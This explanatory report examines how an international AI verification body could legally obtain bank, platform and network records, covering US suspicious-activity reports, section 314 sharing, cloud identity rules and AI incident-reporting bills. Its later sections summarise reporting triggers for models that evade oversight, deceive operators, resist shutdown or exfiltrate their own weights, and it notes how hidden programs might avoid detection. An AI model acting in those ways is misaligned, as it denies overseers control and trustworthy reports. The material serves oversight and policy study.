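# Legal Routes for Giving an AI Verification Body Access to Platform, Payment and Network Records

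## What a verifier would want to see, and who holds it

Verification is how each party to an international agreement checks whether the others are keeping it. In arms control it has involved inspectors, satellites and the exchange of declarations. An agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) could cap the computing power used to train a model, halt certain research, or ban general-purpose autonomous agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. The body that checks compliance, the verifier, could draw part of its evidence from the ordinary business records of online platforms, banks and network operators. Legislatures wrote the rules on who may see such records chiefly with money laundering, criminal investigation and privacy in mind, so those rules might not give a verifier access even to records that would help it.

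A state that stops AI development while its rival continues in secret falls behind, and a state that foresees this has little reason to sign an agreement. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, therefore expect nations to be more willing to agree to rules they can reliably verify. They want a method that misses few violations and detects them before the violator gains a meaningful lead. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define a verification mechanism more modestly, as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that the other is following the rules. By that standard, a bank entry or a log file counts even when it proves nothing on its own.

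No such verifier exists today. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and open a channel for incidents, but according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), neither measure includes any means of enforcement or verification. The same month, more than 20 leaders called for mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres has since asked member states to set up a framework with independent oversight within a year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) has to invent a body, called the "verification authorities", and leaves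 its design open as a political rather than a technical question.

### Why records matter as well as buildings

Most proposals focus on finding hardware, which is easier to find in large quantities. Capacity is usually measured in equivalents of the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that satellites can still find most facilities with the capacity of 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100s the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 the facility fits in a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is hiding anything, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single open analysis.

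Forbidden work can go on well below that size. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of capacity for around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Agents may need even less. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) note in *Signals in the Noise* that an agent that calls a hosted model over the internet can run from a consumer laptop. Inspectors enforcing a ban on agents would therefore find very little physical evidence.

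Such a program cannot easily avoid using other people's systems. It opens accounts, pays for servers and sends traffic, and each of these acts leaves an entry in a record that somebody else keeps. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) rates financial and procurement intelligence as "very well-suited" to uncovering training runs that developers have spread over many small sites. Its support for this rating is an analogy with money laundering, where investigators can spot people who split payments into small sums to stay under a reporting threshold. The same passage concedes that no single intelligence tool defeats a determined evader with a state's resources.

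A program that depends on no outside provider leaves almost no records with third parties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that financial regulation works through banks and other intermediaries, whereas a computer on its owner's premises passes through none. Bollinger and colleagues find the same for agents that run entirely on local machines with freely downloadable models, because there is no billing relationship and no third party can see what the agent does. Some of their interviewees were reassured that models on consumer hardware reason poorly, but that judgement reflects the equipment of early 2026 and may not last.

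### Three kinds of record

Platform records are what a social network, code-hosting site or similar service keeps about its users, including sign-up details, log-in times, posts, uploaded code and private messages. Banks, card companies and payment services hold payment records, which show who owns an account and the amount, recipient and time of each payment. Network records are held by firms that carry or host traffic, such as internet access providers, backbone carriers and cloud companies. They show which address connected to which, when, and how much data was transferred. The company or authority that has a record is the data holder. One firm may hold several kinds of record. A cloud provider, for example, has its customer's name, the invoices and the traffic logs of the rented machines.

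Communications law also sorts data by how much they reveal. Subscriber data identify the person or firm behind an account. Traffic data give a communication's time, duration, volume and the addresses at both ends, but not its substance. Content data are the substance, such as the text of a message or the code in a private repository. Legislators usually protect content most strictly, so an authority that can get a subscriber's name with a written demand may need a judge's warrant for the messages. Encryption hides content from the network operator but leaves times, volumes and, usually, addresses visible. Bank records fit these categories poorly because they contain hardly any content beyond a payment reference and have their own secrecy rules.

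A holder also cannot hand over records it never collected. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time and disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* A verifier that asked Anthropic for all accounts of a given nationality would have faced the same problem.

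### Legal basis and purpose limitation

The holder of a record needs a legal basis to share it, meaning a rule that permits or requires the transfer. A bank has such a rule when it reports a suspicious payment to its national authority, but it would currently have to find one before sending the same record to an international AI inspectorate.

Purpose limitation is the rule that an organisation may not freely reuse data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Where the rule applies, it can also bind the next recipient, so a police force with log-in records from a fraud case cannot simply forward them to a treaty body. Nearly every record a verifier would want was first collected for billing, fraud control or a criminal case.

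### How far verification research has looked at these records

Wasil and colleagues list financial intelligence as one of ten verification methods. Banks would flag large or unusual purchases of specialised AI hardware and watch payments to known chip makers, and governments would compare the results with customs data. The precedent is the US system of suspicious-activity reports, which banks must file confidentially when a transaction looks criminal. The weakness they list is that buyers could use shell companies, which have no real business and hide their owners.

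They class the method under national technical means, the methods that a state can use without the consent of the state it suspects. This is right for payments that cross the watching state's own banks. But the American precedent is a domestic duty on domestic banks, and a payment between two banks in the suspect's country would come to the attention of the suspect's own authorities instead. The method also looks for hardware purchases, so it would miss a programme that rents its servers. Scher describes financial intelligence that would detect chip rentals and hiring, but in his catalogue of 28 mechanisms he uses it to watch organisations already under suspicion. To find unknown projects he turns to human and signals intelligence, and he expects AI research to be harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes of the past.

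Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and sorted their measures into categories. Financial intelligence appears in two proposals, those of Wasil and colleagues and of Scher and Thiergart. Signals intelligence, which would include intercepted network traffic, also appears in two, as do identity checks on the customers of computing providers. Registries of chip locations and on-site inspectors each appear in seven, and satellite surveillance in six. No category covers the account records of online platforms, partly because the comparison includes only agreements that work by controlling hardware. An agreement on AI agents would need a different list of measures.

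The comparison also leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, though Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that these "may bind earlier than technical limits". With company records they normally do, because copying a log file takes minutes and the dispute is about who may ask for it.

Bollinger and colleagues come closest to covering the records themselves, although they study AI systems that escape human control, not treaties. From the literature and 14 expert interviews, they listed twelve observable traces and rated each for feasibility and detection value. Public activity on code repositories rates high on feasibility and medium on value. Outbound traffic to the providers of hosted models rates medium on feasibility and high on value. Unexpected external connections or replication across infrastructure rates high on value but low on feasibility. They note in brackets that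 its feasibility becomes high "with regulatory access", which makes it the only rating in the list that depends on the law.

They also sort infrastructure traces into three tiers. Anyone can collect open traces, semi-open traces require access to a platform or network, and closed traces require legal process, inside access or physical presence at the machine. The most informative traces are closed. Elsewhere they name cloud providers' logs, billing records, network flow data and model providers' internal logs as the private data that matter most. One of their interviewees thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share safety data voluntarily and saw regulation as the only realistic way to obtain it.

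According to the summary of the same work, existing open-source methods can monitor all three of its priorities for detection, including unexpected connections. That is hard to reconcile with a rating of "low" for anyone without regulatory access. The rating is the safer guide for a verifier. All the ratings are expert judgements, and Bollinger and colleagues say they have had no confirmed incident to test them against.

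### A suspected program, in two versions

We can compare the legal routes using an invented case. Suppose the parties to an agreement have banned general-purpose autonomous agents, and the verifier suspects a program in one of those parties of breaking the ban. The program runs 400 accounts on a code-hosting site and a social network, and it pays for cloud servers through two shell companies. The servers send steady encrypted traffic to a model endpoint, the network address where a hosted model receives requests and returns answers.

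| Part of the footprint | Data holders | Who is behind it | When, how much, with whom | Substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 accounts | Code-hosting site, social network | Names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers from sign-up | Log-in times and network addresses | Code, posts, private messages |
| Payments for servers | Banks, cloud provider | Registered owners of the shell companies, name on the cloud contract | Dates, amounts, payer and payee | Little beyond invoice lines |
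| Traffic to the endpoint | Cloud provider, carriers, operator of the endpoint | Customer who rents the sending machine | Times, volumes, addresses at both ends | Unreadable in transit; the endpoint's operator may have logs |

None of these entries looks like a treaty violation. Marketing firms run hundreds of accounts, and shell companies rent servers for many reasons. Bollinger and colleagues found that traffic to model providers is now so common among ordinary developers that volume alone is not a reliable signal. They estimate that a highly active agent costs about $75 a day in model use. If one agent runs all 400 accounts, the payments may look like an everyday business expense. If each account has its own agent, the total is about $30,000 a day, which a bank might well notice.

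The suspicion grows stronger only when someone combines the records. The accounts may log in from addresses that the cloud provider assigned to one of the shell companies, and the other company may pay for the endpoint. To find these links, the verifier needs records from several holders, covering the same weeks, with names and network addresses left in. An anonymised extract from any one holder would be nearly useless.

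In version A, the program operates in an open country, where platforms, banks and carriers do business across borders and answer to courts. Some of the data holders may be foreign companies. In version B, the program uses only domestic services behind a closed national internet, where the state blocks foreign services, keeps data in the country or can cut outside connections. One government, which may be running the program itself, then has authority over the code-hosting site, the social network, the cloud provider, the banks and the model endpoint. The records can be as detailed as in version A, but no one abroad holds a copy.

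## Suspicious-activity reports: how bank records reach the state in the United States

In version A of the invented case, two shell companies pay for cloud servers through commercial banks. If one of those banks is in the United States, it may have to report the payments to the government before any investigator asks. Few other data holders have such a duty. The duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records of their customers' dealings and to send certain reports to the Treasury. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects the reports. It is the American financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national office that receives and analyses them.

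### From an alert to a filed report

A suspicious-activity report (SAR) usually starts with an alert from the bank's monitoring software, which compares transactions with known patterns of crime and with the customer's normal behaviour. An employee then checks the account and either closes the alert or opens a case. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group of large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions and counted roughly 16 million alerts and 640,000 SARs in 2017, or one report for every 25 alerts.

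The legal power behind the report is section 5318(g) of title 31 of the US Code. In the text that OpenJurist reproduces, it allows the Treasury Secretary to require any financial institution to report a suspicious transaction "relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation". The detailed conditions for banks are in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, part of the government's online collection of federal rules. A bank must file when a transaction, or several added together, comes to at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

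- The money comes from illegal activity, or the customer is disguising it as part of a plan to break federal law.
- The customer has arranged the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's own requirements.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or does not fit the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after looking into it.

One highly active agent is estimated to cost $75 a day, so the program's payments for one would take 67 days to reach $5,000. With a separate agent for each of the 400 accounts, they would pass $5,000 on the first day. But the amount alone does not trigger a SAR. A bank that believes its customer is a software firm has no reason to question a cloud bill. It might question the bill if the customer had registered as a furniture importer, but the SAR would then describe an apparent shell company and probably not mention AI.

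The bank must file a suspicious-activity report (SAR) within 30 days of first detecting the facts that call for one, or within 60 days if it cannot yet identify a suspect. If the matter needs immediate attention, such as a laundering scheme still in progress, the bank must also telephone the police or another law enforcement authority at once. It must keep the SAR and the supporting documents for five years and give the documents to FinCEN, law enforcement agencies or its supervisors on request. Filing a SAR therefore gives these bodies access to some of the underlying records without a court order.

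Neither the bank nor its staff may tell the customer, or any other outsider, that a SAR exists. If a court subpoenas one, the bank must refuse and inform FinCEN. The secrecy does not cover the facts, transactions and documents on which the SAR is based. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that US regulators repeated this distinction in September 2026, assuring banks that they may ask customers about odd payments and tell them that an account was blocked because of suspected fraud. The bank is also protected from liability to the customer for filing a SAR or for not disclosing that it did.

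### Who may search the database

In 1996 FinCEN laid the groundwork for a single form, a single filing point and one database for all SARs from banks and similar institutions. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), financial institutions filed 4.8 million SARs that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which are required for cash payments of more than $10,000 whether or not they look suspicious.

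About 464 federal, state and local agencies can search these data through FinCEN's own tool, and they did so 2.52 million times in fiscal 2025. A few federal agencies hold the data in their own systems and ran another 61.38 million searches there. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) describes how an agency gains access. The agency writes to FinCEN to explain why it needs the data, FinCEN's staff decide whether that need fits the purposes of the Bank Secrecy Act, and the agency and FinCEN sign a memorandum of understanding.

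A verifier's work would therefore have to fit those purposes. The purposes listed in U.S. Code's *Records and Reports on Monetary Instruments Transactions* (2020) include criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, and intelligence work "to protect against terrorism". They do not include checking compliance with an arms-control or AI agreement. An American regulator with an AI statute to enforce could probably rely on the word "regulatory", whereas an international inspectorate has no similar basis for access. The Privacy Act of 1974 also lets FinCEN pass on personal records as a "routine use" only if that use is compatible with the purpose for which they were collected.

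Practice has been looser than the rules. FinCEN began giving some agencies complete copies of the data in 2005, and the auditors found no record of why it did this or how it judged each request. It also didn't check later whether the agencies still needed the copies. By 2019, eleven agencies had copies and had given about 35,000 users access to them. FinCEN accepted all 14 of the auditors' recommendations. It says it now reassesses each arrangement every five years, but the auditors have not yet verified this.

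Such a collection also attracts intruders. In November 2026 FinCEN disclosed "unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems" (Trapnell 2026, *Treasury's financial crime unit hit by cyber intrusion*). FinCEN took some systems offline but kept the filing portal running, and extended deadlines for affected filers (Otto 2026, *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*). States will have this case in mind when they consider giving a verifier its own copy of their bank reports.

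### Asking the banks: section 314

A bank can file a SAR only about activity it notices. Section 314 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks, adds two ways to look for something specific.

Under section 314(a), investigators can ask banks across the country whether they have dealings with a named suspect. The agency must have credible evidence that gives it reasonable grounds to suspect the person of terrorism or money laundering. FinCEN checks the request and normally sends out a list of names every two weeks. The institutions search their current accounts, accounts from the past 12 months and transactions from the past six months, and have two weeks to report any match. A reply confirms only that an account or transaction exists, and the agency needs a subpoena or similar legal process to get the statements. This is hit/no-hit matching, in which the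 investigator learns where a record is held before anyone discloses its contents.

In fiscal 2025, FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests, all but 58 about money laundering. They named 6,883 subjects, went to 13,887 institutions and produced 64,259 matches, about nine per subject. Foreign police can also use the procedure if their country gives American investigators comparable access.

Section 314(b) lets financial institutions share information with each other. Each must notify FinCEN every year that it wants to take part, check that the other institution has done the same, and keep the information secure. They may use the information only to identify and report possible money laundering or terrorism, or to decide whether to keep a customer or carry out a transaction. They may discuss the customer but may not show each other a SAR. If they meet these conditions, the law protects them from liability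 for sharing.

More than 7,200 institutions had registered to share information under section 314(b) in fiscal 2025, and over 65,480 SARs, about 1.4 per cent of the year's total, mentioned such an exchange. In the invented case, the two shell companies' banks could use section 314(b) to discover that both customers pay for parts of the same operation. They could not ask the code-hosting site about the 400 accounts, because platforms and cloud providers are not financial institutions. Section 314(b) therefore does not cover the links between industries, which would matter most to a verifier.

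### How many reports does anyone use?

FinCEN publishes no figure for the share of suspicious-activity reports (SARs) that investigators open. Since 2021 Congress has required the Attorney General to report each year on a similar measure, how often the data contain "actionable information" that leads to a subpoena, a warrant or another official step. FinCEN's own review instead counts searches and investigations.

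Its best evidence comes from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. They searched the database in 94 per cent of their cases in fiscal 2025, and 88.6 per cent of the cases they opened had at least one Bank Secrecy Act filing connected with the main suspect. But only 11.7 per cent of their new investigations began with a filing, and in nine-tenths of those the filing was a SAR. So the reports help investigate existing suspects far more often than they reveal new ones. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found in 2020 that more than 72 per cent of the personnel it surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Like the IRS figures, this one measures investigators' use of the reports and does not show what share of the reports is used.

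According to FBI figures in the same review, about 20,100 SARs in fiscal 2025 named a person under investigation in five of the bureau's programmes, which cover financial crime, terrorism, drugs, corruption and organised crime. That is roughly 0.4 per cent of all SARs filed that year. The share gives an idea of scale, but it is not a usage rate, because it covers a single agency and a SAR may become useful years later.

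Banks have long complained that they report too much. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, institutions that kept track said a median of 4 per cent of their SARs led to any follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The economist Előd Takáts explained why banks over-report in a 2011 article on "crying wolf". A bank knows more about its customer than it can prove to a regulator. It risks a fine if it fails to report a criminal, while a needless report costs it little. As fines rise, banks report more and more innocent customers, until the reports give the government almost no information. The fines can be large. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, and in August 2026 it fined the broker UBS Financial Services $125 million.

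Defenders of the system reply that a report can be useful even if nobody reads it when it arrives. Investigators search the database by name, so an old SAR about a minor figure can supply an address or a second account when that name comes up again. Analysts can also study thousands of reports together. In September 2026 FinCEN linked 33,904 filings to investment scams run by overseas criminal centres and put the suspicious sums at about $12.7 billion. In FinCEN's survey of about 1,400 users of its search tool, 90 per cent said the data helped them identify new leads, though FinCEN warns that the response rate was low.

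Both sides have a point, but a verifier would have more reason to worry than the police. Fraud is common, so even a careless filter catches plenty of it. Reports of an AI program that breaks an international ban would be extremely rare among 4.8 million SARs, and most banks would not know what such a program looks like. The database would not help much until the verifier had a name, an address or a company to search for.

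### Why the Supreme Court allowed the system

In two decisions from the 1970s, the US Supreme Court rejected the view that giving bank records to the government without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches.

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the new Bank Secrecy Act by six votes to three against a challenge by a bankers' association, a bank, a civil liberties group and several customers. The majority reasoned that requiring a bank to keep copies of cheques is not a search, because the bank is a party to the transaction and the government sees nothing until it uses legal process. The Court also rejected the banks' objection to reporting large domestic cash payments, holding that banks have no absolute right to conduct their business in secret. It declined to rule on the customers' objection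 to these reports because none of the customers had claimed to have made such a payment. Justices Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, who joined the majority, warned that a significant extension of the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that Mitch Miller could not have his bank records excluded from evidence. Agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery in Georgia had used defective subpoenas to obtain his cheques and deposit slips from two banks. The Court held that the papers were the banks' business records, not his own, and that a person who reveals his affairs to a bank takes the risk that the bank will pass the information on. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

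Neither case was about SARs, which came two decades later, and the Court has not ruled directly on SARs since. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it limited the doctrine by refusing to apply *Miller* to long-term records of a mobile phone's location, but it left the decision on bank records standing.

Congress restored some protection in the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which normally requires federal agencies to notify customers and follow a formal procedure before obtaining bank records. SARs are exempt. The Act protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people, so the two shell companies in the invented case would have no rights under it. The main obstacle to a verifier seeking corporate customers' records is the lack of a rule giving it the right to request them, rather than the Constitution or this statute.

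### The proposed rule of April 2026

Banks must also run an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to rewrite the rules for these programmes. The proposal covers eleven types of business, including banks, casinos, insurers and dealers in precious metals (FinCEN, 2026). In a one-page summary, FinCEN describes it as a move away from "check-the-box" compliance (FinCEN, 2026).

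Under the proposal described in McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* (2026), firms would have to direct more of their resources to higher-risk customers and activities, and take account of the government's published list of priorities. Regulators would judge separately whether a bank has designed a proper programme and whether the bank carries it out. Once the design is sound, they could generally take enforcement action over the programme only for a significant or systemic failure. Banking supervisors would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before a major action. The compliance officer would have to be in the United States.

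The proposal would not change the filing duty. Missed SARs would still carry the same risk of punishment, because the softer enforcement standard does not cover them. The incentive Takáts described would therefore remain, and McDermott doubts that the proposal would fundamentally change the American system.

The proposal also leaves in place the limits on sharing SARs with staff abroad. Overseas personnel generally may not see them, though a bank may send one to its foreign head office or controlling company so that these can manage risk across the group. In 2022 FinCEN considered a pilot scheme that would have let banks share SARs with foreign affiliates. According to Orrick's *Six Things to Know About FinCEN's Proposed SAR Sharing Pilot Program* (2022), the scheme would have excluded China, Russia, states under US sanctions and any country that cannot keep the information safe. The exclusion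 of China, which would have covered even a bank's own branch in Beijing, suggests that the US government will hesitate to give SARs to an inspectorate with Chinese staff.

The comment period ended on 9 June 2026. In July the Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other banking regulators in April, issued a matching proposal. On 26 October Morrison Foerster still described the rules as proposed, and no final version had appeared by the end of November.

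Other decisions of 2026 did take effect, and they reduce what the state knows about companies like the two in the invented case. In January 2021 Congress had ordered a register of companies' real owners, partly to discourage the use of shell corporations. Since 14 August 2026 FinCEN has permanently exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to that register. In November it also dropped a 2020 plan to lower from $3,000 to $250 the threshold for collecting identifying information on cross-border payments, as Keely (2026) reports in *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. Banks must still identify the owners of their corporate customers. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a proposal to make permanent an exemption from doing so again each time a customer opens a new account.

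### Could a verifier use the route?

Under current American law, a breach of an AI agreement would not in itself oblige a bank to file a report. The duty covers possible violations of law or regulation, and an international agreement that Congress has not written into domestic law will usually create no offence to report. A bank may voluntarily report a possible violation of any law, with the same immunity as for a required report, but it has no reason to look for breaches of the agreement and would file only if the payments seemed suspicious for other reasons. A well-funded laboratory that broke the agreement's rules under its own name and paid its bills on time would look like an ordinary customer.

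This part is comparatively easy to fix. If Congress made it a federal offence to run a banned agent, the existing SAR rule would cover customers who hid funds as part of a plan to do so, with no change to the Bank Secrecy Act. FinCEN would then have to tell banks what to look for, as it regularly does through public alerts. In 2023, FinCEN and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued an alert on export-control evasion that gave banks a key phrase to include in their SARs so that analysts could find them later. A similar alert could describe companies with no visible business that buy AI chips or rent large numbers of servers. It would still produce many false alarms, for the reasons Takáts gives.

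Section 314 is tied to terrorism and money laundering, so creating a new offence would not be enough to make it available. Congress would also have to add the offence to the list of crimes that can support a money-laundering charge. Even then, ordinary domestic payments from legitimate funds would not count as laundering. Transfers into or out of the United States that are meant to promote a listed crime count whatever the source of the money, so a program that used foreign cloud providers would be more exposed than one that used only domestic providers.

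Getting a report to a body outside the United States is much harder. A bank may disclose a SAR only to FinCEN, American law enforcement and its own supervisors, apart from limited sharing within its corporate group. Officials may pass one on only as part of duties consistent with the Act. Separate Treasury regulations let the Secretary give reported information to an agency of a foreign government that states a criminal, tax or regulatory purpose, and FinCEN exchanges information with its counterparts in other countries. An international verifier is neither a foreign government's agency nor a national financial intelligence unit. The Treasury has some discretion to disclose for other reasons that fit the Act's purposes, but only a very broad reading of those purposes would cover treaty verification.

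Hit/no-hit matching by the verifier against the SAR database would not solve the problem, because a "yes" would reveal that a SAR exists, which the law forbids. Matching against the banks' own account records, as under section 314(a), would avoid this because the answer concerns an account, not a report.

The most practical route under present law is through an American agency, which could use a SAR as a lead, obtain the underlying bank records by subpoena and pass on the relevant facts without mentioning the SAR. The agency would need its own investigation to justify the subpoena, and separate secrecy rules would apply if a grand jury issued it. The verifier would also have to trust the agency's choice of which facts to share, which makes the arrangement weak if the suspected program belongs to the US government or to a company it favours.

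To give the verifier direct access, Congress would have to name verifying the agreement as a purpose of the Act and name the verifier as a lawful recipient. It would also have to decide what the verifier may tell other member states, since a SAR contains an unproven suspicion about a person who does not know about it. Congress could limit access to confirmed matches on named companies, which would expose far fewer people than sharing a copy of the database.

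None of these amendments would help much with version B. A program that pays domestic suppliers in local currency through domestic banks generates no American report. The US system would apply only if some of the money passed through an American bank, as international dollar payments commonly do. FinCEN relies on this routing when it asks banks to watch for Iran's shadow banking networks, which it described in a June 2025 advisory. Those networks need foreign currency because they sell oil abroad, but an AI program that already has its chips may need none.

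## Reporting duties for AI developers and cloud providers

A bank sees only an AI program's payments, but the companies that rent the program servers or sell it access to a model see much more. In the invented case, the operator of the model endpoint may have logged every request the program sent. American officials have tried to give such companies duties like those of banks. One difference that matters to a verifier is that banks report on their customers, while most of the newer AI rules would have developers report on their own models.

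### The cloud-customer rule of 2024

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, proposed that American cloud companies check the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", where a customer rents servers and runs its own software on them. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes how hackers abroad rent American servers, use them for theft or espionage, and quickly move to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record their customers' identities.

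The proposal implemented two presidential orders. Donald Trump's order of January 2021 called for the identity checks. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 added a requirement closer to a suspicious-activity report. A cloud company would have to tell the Commerce Department if it knew a foreign customer was using its servers to train a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The report had to give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers would have filed the same reports through their American suppliers.

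Even if it had been in force, this rule would probably have missed the program in the invented case, because the program runs agents on a finished model and the reporting duty applied only to training. The identity checks would have covered the two shell companies only if they were foreign, and even then the companies could have shown genuine registration papers. The checks would still have improved the records, since cloud companies had told the department that they normally asked customers for an e-mail address and a payment method but collected no uniform set of data.

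Industry criticized the proposal as expensive and easy to evade. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology-policy think tank, cited Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers that had used valid accounts and stayed hidden for a long time. The Chamber represents companies that would have borne the cost, but the Volt Typhoon example is a valid warning for a verifier because its most important suspects would also have state backing.

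The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and no final rule followed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists the document as not finalised, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still lists it as under consultation. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports but not for the identity checks, which rest on the 2021 order.

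### Customer checks through export control

BIS also issued an interim rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that is meant to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting American AI chips in third countries. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a company headquartered in one of those countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed adjusted for numerical precision. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

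The supplier has to ask the data centre who its customers are. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the supplier may also have to identify those customers' own customers, which existing contracts may not allow. If the data centre refuses to answer, Katten warns, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a refusal more cautiously, as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve.

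These files would help a verifier by connecting a data centre to the real owner behind a customer. But the rule's coverage depends on nationality and chip quantity, and 400 agents calling a hosted model need far fewer than 760 chips of their own. The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service was outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and had supported a bill to extend its powers.

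### Proposals to make compute providers report

Researchers have suggested going further. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviews a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that the US government require suppliers of computing power for advanced AI to run know-your-customer checks. Heim and other co-authors later proposed that these suppliers secure the hardware, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include checks on compute buyers in a plan for a worldwide pause in large training runs.

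These proposals suit training better than agents. A training customer is usually a large, identifiable company that commits to a long job. Ansari notes that agents produce huge numbers of small requests, many written by software, and checking each one intrudes much further on users' privacy. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring or controlling models in use and found that fifteen already had supporting commercial technology. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the service itself, which is the situation in version B. The ratings are one author's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of them.

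Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose auditing how much computing capacity a cloud provider has allotted to each customer. They rate the method as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and they expect such methods to help monitor future international agreements. Accredited private auditors could do the work, although the accreditation system does not exist yet. Auditors might be a convenient source of information for a verifier, since a treaty could require them to report to the verifier as well as to their own government. The verifier would then not depend on a government agency's decision to share the information.

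### The AI Incident Reporting Act

In June 2026 Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a bill that would apply to developers directly. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Anyone who develops or trains such a model, or modifies one substantially enough, would have to send the Secretary a detailed report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that one of these things had happened:

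- The model tried to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access. Behaviour that a test was designed to provoke does not count unless it indicates how the model would behave in deployment.
- Someone stole the model's weights, the numerical values needed to run it, or made a credible attempt, or the model tried to copy them out itself.
- The model showed capabilities that could seriously assist cyberattacks or the making of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
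- The model showed, without prompting, that it could greatly speed up or automate AI research, with possibly serious implications for national security or public safety.
- One of these harms was likely and only luck or an outsider prevented it.

The Secretary could add categories by regulation. Developers would have to report faster if the danger was imminent, and the Secretary would then have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders and committee heads. A violation could cost up to $2 million for each day it continued. The Secretary could also demand records and issue subpoenas to check compliance.

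In return, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no American government body could use it to regulate or penalise that developer, except for breaches of the reporting duty. Agencies could still act on the information to prevent a risk to the public, and prosecutors could rely on evidence they had obtained independently.

The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June as H.R. 9477. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows no amendments or co-sponsors. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* reports that Moran told Reuters his bill might become law sooner than the Great American AI Act because it is narrower.

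A rival bill in the same committee, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced on 23 July and came out of the broader package that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte worked on. It would require the largest developers to report safety incidents to a new Commerce official. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes that official's powers. According to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and would also have to appear in a public register and disclose their real owners. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

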